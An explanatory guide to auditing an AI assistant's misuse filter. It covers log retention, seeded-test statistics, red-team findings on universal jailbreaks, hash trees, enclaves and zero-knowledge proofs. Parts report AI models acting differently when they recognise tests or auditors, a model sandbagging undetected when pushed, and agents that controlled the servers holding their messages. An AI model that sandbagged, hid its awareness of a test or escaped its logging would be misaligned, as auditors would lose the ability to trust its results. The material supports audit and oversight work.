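An auditor who arrives in September to check a claim about March needs records that are six months old. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation and logs, as Verma and colleagues note. Article 18 requires them to keep the documentation for ten years, but Article 19 requires them to keep the logs for only at least six months. A filter on a general-purpose assistant may not count as high-risk, in which case its developer can choose a shorter period.

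Privacy law, however, restricts how long a developer can keep logs for auditors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can in many cases ask for deletion. Conversations with an assistant contain a lot of personal data. A developer that stores all 10 million for years in case an auditor wants them will struggle to justify this, particularly if the audit is voluntary. The GDPR is more permissive about storage that a law requires, so a legal duty to be audited would also resolve part of the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy.

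Most of the records on the auditor's list contain little personal data, so the developer can keep version histories, threshold changes, test results and traffic counts for years. It can also keep one line per conversation with the time, route, score and a coded account number, though a code that someone can trace back to a person still counts as personal data and needs its own time limit. Deciding which unflagged conversations to keep in full is harder. A random sample is of little use for finding misses, because 10,000 conversations from March would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the 20 that the filter missed. It is better to keep the text of those that scored just below the threshold and delete the rest on schedule. Starting the audit during the period it covers also helps, because the auditor can draw a sample before the developer deletes anything.

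A developer should stop deleting records as soon as someone discovers an incident. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the server its agents had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI says this erased the messages stored there. METR later saw only one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps were missing from the days in between. Replacing a compromised server is good security practice, but the developer should copy the old one first.

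### A checklist for the filter

For an audit of the claim about 1 to 31 March, the developer of the invented filter would provide the following. The right-hand column shows how the auditor can check that nothing is missing.

| What the developer provides | How the auditor checks that it is complete |
|---|---|
| Every version of the model and filter, with start and end times | The times cover the whole month on the website and the app, without gaps |
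| Every change to the flagging score, with the date, person and reason | No conversation that scored 0.8 or more went unflagged |
| One log line for each of the 10 million conversations | The total matches the web servers' own count |
| The text of all 5,000 flagged conversations, and of unflagged ones that scored 0.6 or more | The number of texts matches the number of such scores in the log |
| A case record for every flag, from alert to decision | There are 5,000 flags and 5,000 case records |
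| All test plans and results, including failed and abandoned tests | Each test run in the computing records has a plan and a result |
| The release decisions for model 4.2 and filter 7, with the evidence and objections | The people who approved the release, interviewed separately, remember the same evidence |
| A register of accounts, routes and periods without the filter | Every route to the model appears either in the filter's log or in the register |
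| Incidents and near misses, with causes and repairs | Serious complaints to customer support also appear in the incident log |
| Test accounts on every public route, with the filter's score for each test conversation | Each test conversation appears in the filter's log |
| Private interviews, with written permission for staff to share confidential information | The auditor chooses the names from a full staff list |
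| A written deletion schedule, suspended for March's records until the audit ends | Randomly chosen records from 1 March still exist on the last day of the audit |

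## Testing whether the safety system works

Good records show an auditor what a filter did in March, but not how it would have handled requests that nobody sent, so the auditor also has to run tests. A sensible order starts with the tests that take the least effort. The auditor follows one case through the system, repeats some of the developer's tests, sends known harmful requests through the live system, reads some of what the system let through, and finally brings in skilled attackers. Reading the 5,000 conversations the filter flagged can't replace these tests, because those conversations don't include any that the filter missed.

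### Following one case through the system

The auditor sends a single harmful conversation from a test account and follows it through the safety system, a test that accountants call a walkthrough. For example, the conversation might reach the web server at 10:02, filter 7 might score it 0.93, a flag might appear in the review queue, and a reviewer might suspend the account that afternoon. The auditor compares each step with the developer's written procedure. If flags from the phone app go to a queue that nobody reads, one walkthrough on the app will probably reveal it.

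Walkthroughs are more useful when a safety system has several stages. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a document on safety testing released with the model, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then determines which of those to block, so a harmful request is blocked only if both stages flag it. If each stage caught 90% of the harmful requests that reached it, together they would catch only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). A developer that tested the stages separately could report 90% for each even though nearly one in five harmful requests got through.

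A walkthrough shows that the stages are connected and that the records match what happened, but it covers only one case, so it cannot show how often the system works.

### Repeating the developer's tests

Next, the auditor repeats a check that the developer says it carried out, a step called reperformance. Suppose the developer reports that it sent filter 7 2,000 harmful requests before release and that the filter missed 12. The auditor draws 59 of the 2,000 requests at random and runs them again. If 1 in 20 of the reported results were wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

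The same version of a filter should normally give the same conversation the same score, so the developer has to explain any difference. The cause may be a changed threshold or a mistake in recording the results. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor has to run each request several times and compare the rates. The auditor also has to check the grading. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio counts an answer as a refusal if a panel of AI models judges that it does not really answer the request, but another grader might classify the same answer differently.

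Auditors who rerun a developer's tests can catch honest mistakes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests on 22 September because of a misconfiguration.

Reperformance cannot show whether the developer chose good tests in the first place, so the auditor also needs new ones.

### Seeded tests and how many are enough

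A seeded test is a known harmful case that the auditor sends through the live system to see whether the safety system catches it. For the filter, the auditor writes harmful conversations, sends them through the public website and app, and looks up each one in the filter's log. Unlike with real traffic, the auditor knows in advance which conversations are harmful, so every test conversation without a flag is a miss.

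Auditors should send their tests from many accounts. OpenAI says it may apply stricter blocking to an account when its monitoring detects repeated signs of misuse. If a developer does this and the auditor uses only one account, most of the tests will measure the stricter blocking rather than the protection a new attacker would face.

The number of tests depends on the claim. If the filter misses a share *p* of harmful conversations, it catches any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and catches all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a filter that is only just at the claimed limit to have no more than a 5% chance of catching everything. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

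*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 in 100, the result is 298.1, which the auditor rounds up to 299 tests. A similar calculation gives the number needed if the auditor allows one miss.

| Claimed limit on misses | Tests needed if none may be missed | Tests needed if one may be missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Auditors would call this 95% confidence, meaning that a filter which misses 1 in 100 would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

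If no misses are allowed, a good filter can fail the audit. A filter that misses only 1 in 1,000 is ten times better than the developer claims, yet it has about a 26% chance of missing at least one of 299 tests. With 473 tests and one miss allowed, its chance of failing drops to about 8%. The auditor has to choose between these rules before testing. Otherwise, after one miss in 299, the auditor might be tempted to keep adding tests until the result looked acceptable.

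The developer's written claim specifies 1,000 tests, and 16 or more misses count as proof that the claim is false. The results support the claim with 95% confidence only if the filter misses no more than 4. A result of 5 to 15 misses is inconclusive, and the auditor should report it that way instead of calling it a pass.

Exposing a bad filter takes far fewer tests than confirming a good one. The invented filter misses 20% of harmful conversations, so 299 tests would show about 60 misses, and even 14 tests would have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

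### When these figures do not apply

The figures hold only for the kinds of cases the auditor sampled. Suppose a third of real harmful conversations are disguised, and the filter misses 60% of those but catches every plainly worded one. It then misses 20% overall. If only 1 in 20 of the auditor's tests is disguised, the same filter will miss about 3% of them. That rate is correct for the tests but understates how often the filter fails in real use. Since nobody knows the real mix, the auditor should report a separate rate for each kind of request, so each kind needs its own 299 tests.

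Published results have the same problem. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases and 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity cases in its own evaluation. The second rate is almost the same as the invented filter's. But OpenAI deliberately made the evaluation hard by mixing borderline cases from real traffic with cases from its investigators and synthetic ones. The monitor may therefore catch a larger share of ordinary misuse than it did in the evaluation, and a smaller share of misuse by someone who studies it.

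The formula also requires the tests to be independent. An auditor might write ten requests and have an AI model reword each one 30 times to make 300. If the filter treats every rewording alike, the auditor has effectively run only ten tests. A filter that misses one request in five would then have an 11% chance of a perfect result (0.8¹⁰), whereas 300 independent tests would almost certainly expose it. Even partial similarity can greatly reduce the effective number of tests, which statisticians estimate as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the size of each group of similar tests and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

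Attackers cause a different problem because they change their requests when one fails. Even if a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, someone who makes 69 independent attempts has an even chance of getting through, and can then reuse whatever worked. Test results also depend heavily on which requests are used. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in one evaluation, but to only 10.3% in another that used prompts designed to break earlier models. Both evaluations tested the model without the product's filters, so neither rate describes the whole product.

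OpenAI trained the later GPT-6 Astra to resist such attacks, and it scored 98.2% on the adversarial biology prompts. Half of the prompts came from an AI attacker not used in training, which makes the improvement more convincing. But the prompts were fixed and aimed at older models, and someone attacking Astra could adapt to its answers.

### Reading what the filter let through

An auditor could also look for misses in a random sample of real traffic. With 20 misses among 9,995,000 unflagged conversations, an auditor who read 10,000 of them would find no misses about 98% of the time. If the filter had missed 500, the auditor would still find none about 61% of the time, so a sample with no misses is almost no evidence that the filter works. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the auditor would have to read about 1.4 million conversations. At a minute each, that would take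 one person about twelve years of full-time work.

Reading a random sample of tasks works better for finding common failures than rare ones. When OpenAI replayed about 50,000 of its staff's coding tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, its automated check found minor misbehaviour in 14.8% of them and more serious misbehaviour in 0.083%. A random sample of 100 tasks would include about 15 minor cases, but an auditor would need to read around 3,600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious case.

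When failures are rare, the auditor has to choose where to look. They could read conversations that scored just below the threshold, if the developer kept them. They could also read other conversations from accounts that the filter has already flagged, since a person whose request fails may well reword it and try again. Suppose the 80 harmful conversations that the filter caught came from 50 accounts, and those accounts had 600 other conversations that month. An auditor could read all 600 in about ten hours. This would not give a miss rate, because those accounts are not typical, but it might reveal new kinds of request to add to the seeded tests.

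### Skilled attackers

Seeded tests measure how a filter handles requests written in advance. To learn how it holds up against people who adapt, the auditor hires a red team to attack it. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards for many different requests without a redesign each time. The red team usually reports how long it took to find a jailbreak, how many kinds of request it worked on, and how much of the model's ability remained.

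The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but the expert time needed to find them varied greatly.

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (earlier model) | Over 7 hours (later model) |
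| Two recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not about biological misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Models with public and private weights | 20 minutes (public) | 5 hours (private) |

The widely repeated statement that safeguards became 40 times harder to break comes from the first comparison. The improvement is real, but it covers only two models and requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The same safeguards may be far weaker on other subjects, as the third row shows, so an auditor can't take a good result on biology as evidence about the filter for cyberattacks. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

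Cybersecurity safeguards have proved harder to secure. According to OpenAI, the institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds in 2026 and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI had also run its own automated search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after the company added further protections. That last result covers only one attack, and the institute kept finding others.

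The institute's testers had help that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier tests of biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI also let them switch off some protections to examine the others separately. An outsider would therefore probably need more hours to carry out the same attack. But a criminal group can spend months, and automation may reduce the effort required. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

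Different teams can also reach different results. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before release. Four private organisations also attacked GPT-6 Astra and found no qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked something the company's policies prohibit and left the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and the company added protections against them. Finding no qualifying jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists, and an auditor who reports such a result should state what counted as a success, what access the attackers had, and how long they spent.

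Attack results do not give a miss rate either. Anthropic urges caution with the frequency estimates from its own searches for misbehaviour in AI models, because those searches deliberately looked for failures. If a red team needs six hours to get past the invented filter, the auditor learns that a skilled attacker can do it in a working day, but not how many of the month's 100 harmful conversations came from people that skilled.

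The auditor should test for false alarms at the same time, as SecureBio did with Astra. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

### Models that respond to who is asking

All these tests assume that the system treats an auditor as it treats anyone else. This is probably true of a simple filter that scores only the text of a conversation, but a language model may treat auditors differently, which matters for tests of a model's own refusals and of AI agents.

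*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory. The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. They gave the model an email address and a short note about the person's work, much as Anthropic's coding tool would.

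The researchers used four tasks in which the user's identity should not have mattered. The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade another answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. The researchers ran about 100 items per task for each identity.

The differences were small on average. With well-known people in AI, Claude reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confidence in solving the problems, than with ordinary users. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and used its written reasoning 4 percentage points more often in the ethical dilemmas. It refused borderline requests from both groups equally often.

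Some identities produced much larger shifts. Amanda Askell's identity lowered Claude's confidence in its own behaviour by 5 points and made it 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Askell leads the training of Claude's character. Another prominent person's identity made Claude 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest effects. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results reveal nothing about the people themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

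The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But they had picked her because her effect on Claude was unusually large. In a full repeat on another company's model, GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th, and other safety researchers had the largest effects. The general pattern therefore seems to extend beyond Claude, although nobody can yet predict which names will affect which model.

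This matters for audits because the people with the largest effects are the kind of people who do them. An auditor who logs in with a work address may get more careful or more trusting behavior from the model than the public does. A shift of a few points would not be enough for the invented filter to pass, but it could decide a close result on a limit of 1 in 100. The study did not show such an effect on safety results. It measured answers to fixed prompts, not performance on critical tasks, and the researchers dropped several tasks that were more clear-cut, including judging whether another AI had cheated, after a small trial showed no effect. Detailed grading instructions also removed the difference in grades in three cases out of four.

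*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also found that models' apparent lean to the left shrank sharply, and in several cases reversed, when the user was explicitly conservative, but barely changed when the user was explicitly progressive. When asked what the person behind a standard test question wanted to hear, the models chose the answer associated with Democrats 75% of the time. The tests had therefore partly measured how the models adjusted their answers to the person they assumed was testing them.

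*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models changed their writing style when told they were being evaluated, and that the change depended on whether the evaluator was a human or an AI. Writing style is very different from safety, but the result is a reason to compare automated tests with some run by people.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute and a member of its staff, despite measures to prevent this.

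Auditors could sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it suspected a test, but this sign is becoming less reliable. Zhong and colleagues found that GLM-4.6 mentioned recognising the user in 64% of its reasoning records, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo noted that the newer model might notice tests less often or might just mention them less often.

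The worst case would be a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. There is less evidence that models do this unprompted. The AI Security Institute had seen none by December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly.

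Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, was not convinced that having people evaluate random interactions would help, because he said it does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

The filter's arithmetic supports Steinhardt on rare harms. Ordinary traffic also can't show how a model would behave in situations that haven't come up yet. But Chiodo's concern remains, because a carefully designed test is of little use if the model recognises it and behaves differently.

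Covert seeded tests partly answer both objections. The auditor chooses the requests, so they can include rare and new situations. They are sent from accounts that look like any other user's, and the auditor can send the same requests from accounts under the auditors' real names to compare the results. Covert testing works well for single conversations but is harder for agents, because a convincing test may need an imitation company with files, colleagues and a history, and any invented detail could help the model detect the test.

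OpenAI has tried to avoid invented details by replaying real tasks with a new model before release. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. Several other models had produced the original traffic, so part of the gap may come from Astra being more suspicious in general. Among tasks where none of the compared models voiced suspicion, GPT-6 Sol had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same improvement as in the full set. This is some evidence that suspicion did not produce the improvement, but the comparison cannot rule out that models recognised the test without mentioning it.

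## Confirming that the audited system is the one in use

A test result applies only to the configuration that the auditor tested. Suppose the developer of the invented misuse filter replaces filter 7 with a better version, filter 8, which misses 3 of an auditor's 1,000 harmful conversations in June. The day after the test, an engineer raises the flagging threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, which leaves users with a weaker filter than the one in the audit report. Or users may never have had the tested filter, because the auditor's accounts ran on a separate server with stricter settings. A developer might arrange this to get a good result, or somebody might set up the accounts carelessly, and the test results would look the same either way.

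Auditors can use several technical methods to check whether the system they tested is the one in use. The methods that take few resources rely heavily on the developer's honesty, and alternatives that rely on it less are resource-intensive or still experimental.

### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. An auditor can keep these 32 bytes instead of a copy of the model's weights, which few developers would hand over.

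During the test, the auditor watches the developer's staff calculate a fingerprint for each part of the deployed configuration: the model's weights, the filter's weights, the standing instructions to the model, the list of tools, and the settings file that contains the flagging threshold. Months later, they repeat the calculation and compare the fingerprints to see which parts, if any, have changed.

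If the fingerprints are public, people can work out the contents of a short file by guessing. For example, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and see which one matches the fingerprint of the developer's threshold. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the settings file and showing that number only to the auditor.

Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but not that the servers answering users are running either of them. A dishonest developer could produce the audited file at every inspection while running a different one. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the fingerprint as completely as rewriting them. When the fingerprints don't match, the auditor needs the developer's record of what changed and why.

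### Tamper-evident logs

A log can also have a fingerprint, and a structure called a hash tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. The developer hashes every entry in the filter's log, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains, then gives the root to the auditor or publishes it. If anyone later changes an entry, the hashes above it change, and the root no longer matches the original.

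To check one of the month's 10 million conversations, the auditor recalculates the root from the conversation's log entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the level below, so the number of levels is log₂(10,000,000), or 23.3, rounded up to 24. The auditor therefore needs 24 hashes, which take up 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the size of the log would add one hash.

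Such a log would have helped METR at OpenAI, where AI agents had controlled the servers that held their messages. If OpenAI had sent a root to an outsider every hour, METR could have checked every message logged before the agents took control.

A hash tree shows that nobody changed an entry after the developer handed over the root. It does not show that the entry was true, since a server running filter 7 could write "filter 8" in its log. It also does not show that the log is complete, because a tree built from 9 million of the 10 million conversations has an equally valid root. The auditor can look for omissions by asking for proof that each test conversation is in the tree. The developer also has to hand over roots often, because if it calculates the root only on the last day of the month, it can rewrite the whole month's log first.

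### Comparing the public service with a reference model

An auditor without access to the developer's machines can compare the public service's answers with those of a reference model. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one mismatch is weak evidence that the models differ. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test. The auditor collects many answers from both the service and the reference model, then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same model.

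Honest services also differ slightly from each other, for example in how much randomness they allow, and a sensitive test could wrongly flag these differences as a swapped model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for the amount of randomness, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the reference model. It compares this count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups. In trials on real providers of two model families, it stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services. It needed only a few hundred requests, which cost cents, to detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a different model.

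Some of these tests work only on models whose weights are public. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for instance, requires the auditor to run an authentic copy of the model. For a closed model, an auditor could store several thousand answers during the audit and use them later as the reference for a two-sample test.

The filter is easier to compare because it should give the same conversation the same score every time. If the auditor can see only whether the filter blocked a conversation, detecting a changed threshold depends on which conversations are tested. Suppose 100 of them scored between 0.80 and 0.89 in June. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let all 100 through, but blatant attacks that scored above 0.95 would still be blocked, so a test using only those would miss the change.

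### Misleading an auditor who sees only answers

A developer trying to deceive an auditor can substitute another version of the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well output-based tests work when a provider substitutes another model at random for some requests, stores the weights less precisely to save money, or tries to evade benchmark tests. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers such cheating undetectable from text alone when the provider does it rarely enough. If a provider diverts 1 request in 100, an auditor who sends 300 will see about three answers from the other model, which are easy to miss among the 297 or so genuine ones.

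The developer can also choose which requests to divert. According to the paper that introduced it, the rank-based test had not been tried against a provider that knew the method, and such a provider could reroute the prompts it expected to give unusual results. A developer that recognised the auditor's accounts or repeated test questions could likewise serve them the audited version and give everyone else something cheaper. Fresh wording and ordinary-looking accounts make this harder, but an auditor cannot rule it out from answers alone. Comparing outputs therefore works well for catching accidents and crude cost-cutting, but poorly for catching a developer that has planned for the auditor.

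An auditor with more access can recompute a sample of real answers. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes, and another party can later check them with a fraction of the original computation. According to Song, checks of this kind require the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random seed that determined the choice of words. A customer has none of these, but an auditor on the developer's premises might. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, because a graphics chip (GPU) can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

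### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. When the enclave starts, the chip takes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with a key that nobody can extract, producing a statement called a hardware attestation. An auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprints with those of the audited software. Because the fingerprints come from the chip, the developer can't pass an inspection just by producing the right file.

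Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to carry this link from the audit to the user in three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the audit, another enclave makes a compressed copy and attests which original it came from.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted tests. The enclave runs them and attests to a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. A public log stores the statement.
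3. An enclave that serves users checks the model's fingerprint against the public log and stops if it does not match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model and its audit result.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Switching from a GPU to ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

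One compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while its full-precision original scored 58.9%. An attestation can prove which original a compressed copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor who tests the copy therefore needs evidence that its refusals or filter scores match those of the version users get.

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test how two organisations could use an enclave together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code, checked the enclave's attestation, and sent in the encrypted model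 and questions. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for confidential material. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, and they spent all but 71 seconds of it agreeing what to run.

Tests with real secrets followed in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI (Miles Brundage's institute) and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from preparing for the test. Showing that Gemini's users get the tested model would also require attestations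 from the servers that answer them.

Those servers are the harder part. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running the largest models at scale, because the weights take several terabytes of memory. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker and its handling of the signing keys, and enclaves give limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically open the machine. Developers have their own reasons to solve these problems. Anthropic, for example, has studied enclaves with Pattern Labs, partly as a defence against theft of its models.

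An attestation covers only the software that the chip measured. If the filter reads its threshold from an outside file after it starts, an engineer can raise the threshold without affecting the attestation. A developer could also run some servers with enclaves and others without, so users' software has to reject any answer without a valid attestation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof gives similar evidence without a trusted chip. It shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a fingerprint of its weights. After the model answers a request, the developer's computer writes out the calculation as a large table of numbers in which every step must satisfy an equation. Random challenges combine these equations into a few quick checks, which a table with a false step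 would almost certainly fail. Random masking keeps the proof from revealing the weights.

These proofs now add much less overhead. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described them as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the overhead of a rival system at 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system.

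| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |
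| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

Sable suits models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed one, by Solberg's estimate. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a check that needs much less computation. The developer puts the record of a calculation into a hash tree and reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. For the same Llama 2 model, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took 12 milliseconds. But the verifier sees only a small part of the calculation, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

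Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for users to check that a response came from the model the developer committed to. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. FlashProve does not check the random choice of words that most chat services use, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short.

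FlashProve and Sable also produce their proofs for a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, whose results vary slightly between machines. The modified version's most likely token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions for Sable, and at 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. A developer could serve the whole-number version to users, but would have to accept the change in quality.

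Song's design instead proves the original model's calculation by checking random samples of it, with a margin for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. The design is at an early stage, and one proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

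A single-token proof may be enough for the misuse filter if the filter is a language model that answers "harmful" or "harmless". At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take less than three hours to prove 1,000 decisions on conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, even if the filter were as large as Maverick. But the filter needs its own commitment, as Song notes for external classifiers. A proof about the assistant's answer doesn't show whether a filter checked it. The developer could also run the filter only when the auditor asks for a proof. To prevent this, the developer has to log every decision in a hash tree and give the auditor the root before the auditor chooses which decisions to check.

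### Accounting for computing power

An auditor can use these methods only on systems they know about. To look for others, the auditor can compare the developer's total computing power with the uses it has disclosed. Suppose the developer has 1,000 AI chips, or 744,000 chip-hours in a 31-day month. It recorded 500,000 chip-hours for serving users, 150,000 for training and tests, and 40,000 for repairs and idle time. The developer has to explain the remaining 54,000, which equal about 73 chips running all month.

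The developer's own usage records may be false, so researchers are working on physical checks. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure how much power chips draw, which can roughly distinguish kinds of work without revealing secrets. In another proposal, the auditor fills a chip's supposedly free memory with random data and demands parts of it back at short notice. If an undisclosed model is occupying that memory, the chip has no room for the data and cannot return it in time. Other groups are working on zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation a training run used.

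This accounting is better at finding large hidden projects than small ones. An unfiltered copy of the assistant running on 8 of the 1,000 chips would use less than 1% of the total, which could easily be within measurement error. The accounting also misses chips that the developer rents elsewhere under another name, unless the auditor sees the developer's payments. Brundage and colleagues rely on such checks mainly at their top assurance levels, which are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor looking for a small unfiltered route will probably learn more from network records and private interviews.

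### When a conclusion expires

Unless the evidence for it turns out to be false, a correct conclusion about the filter in June stays correct, but by October it may no longer help someone decide whether to rely on the filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want it to lapse automatically when an important condition stated in the report no longer holds.

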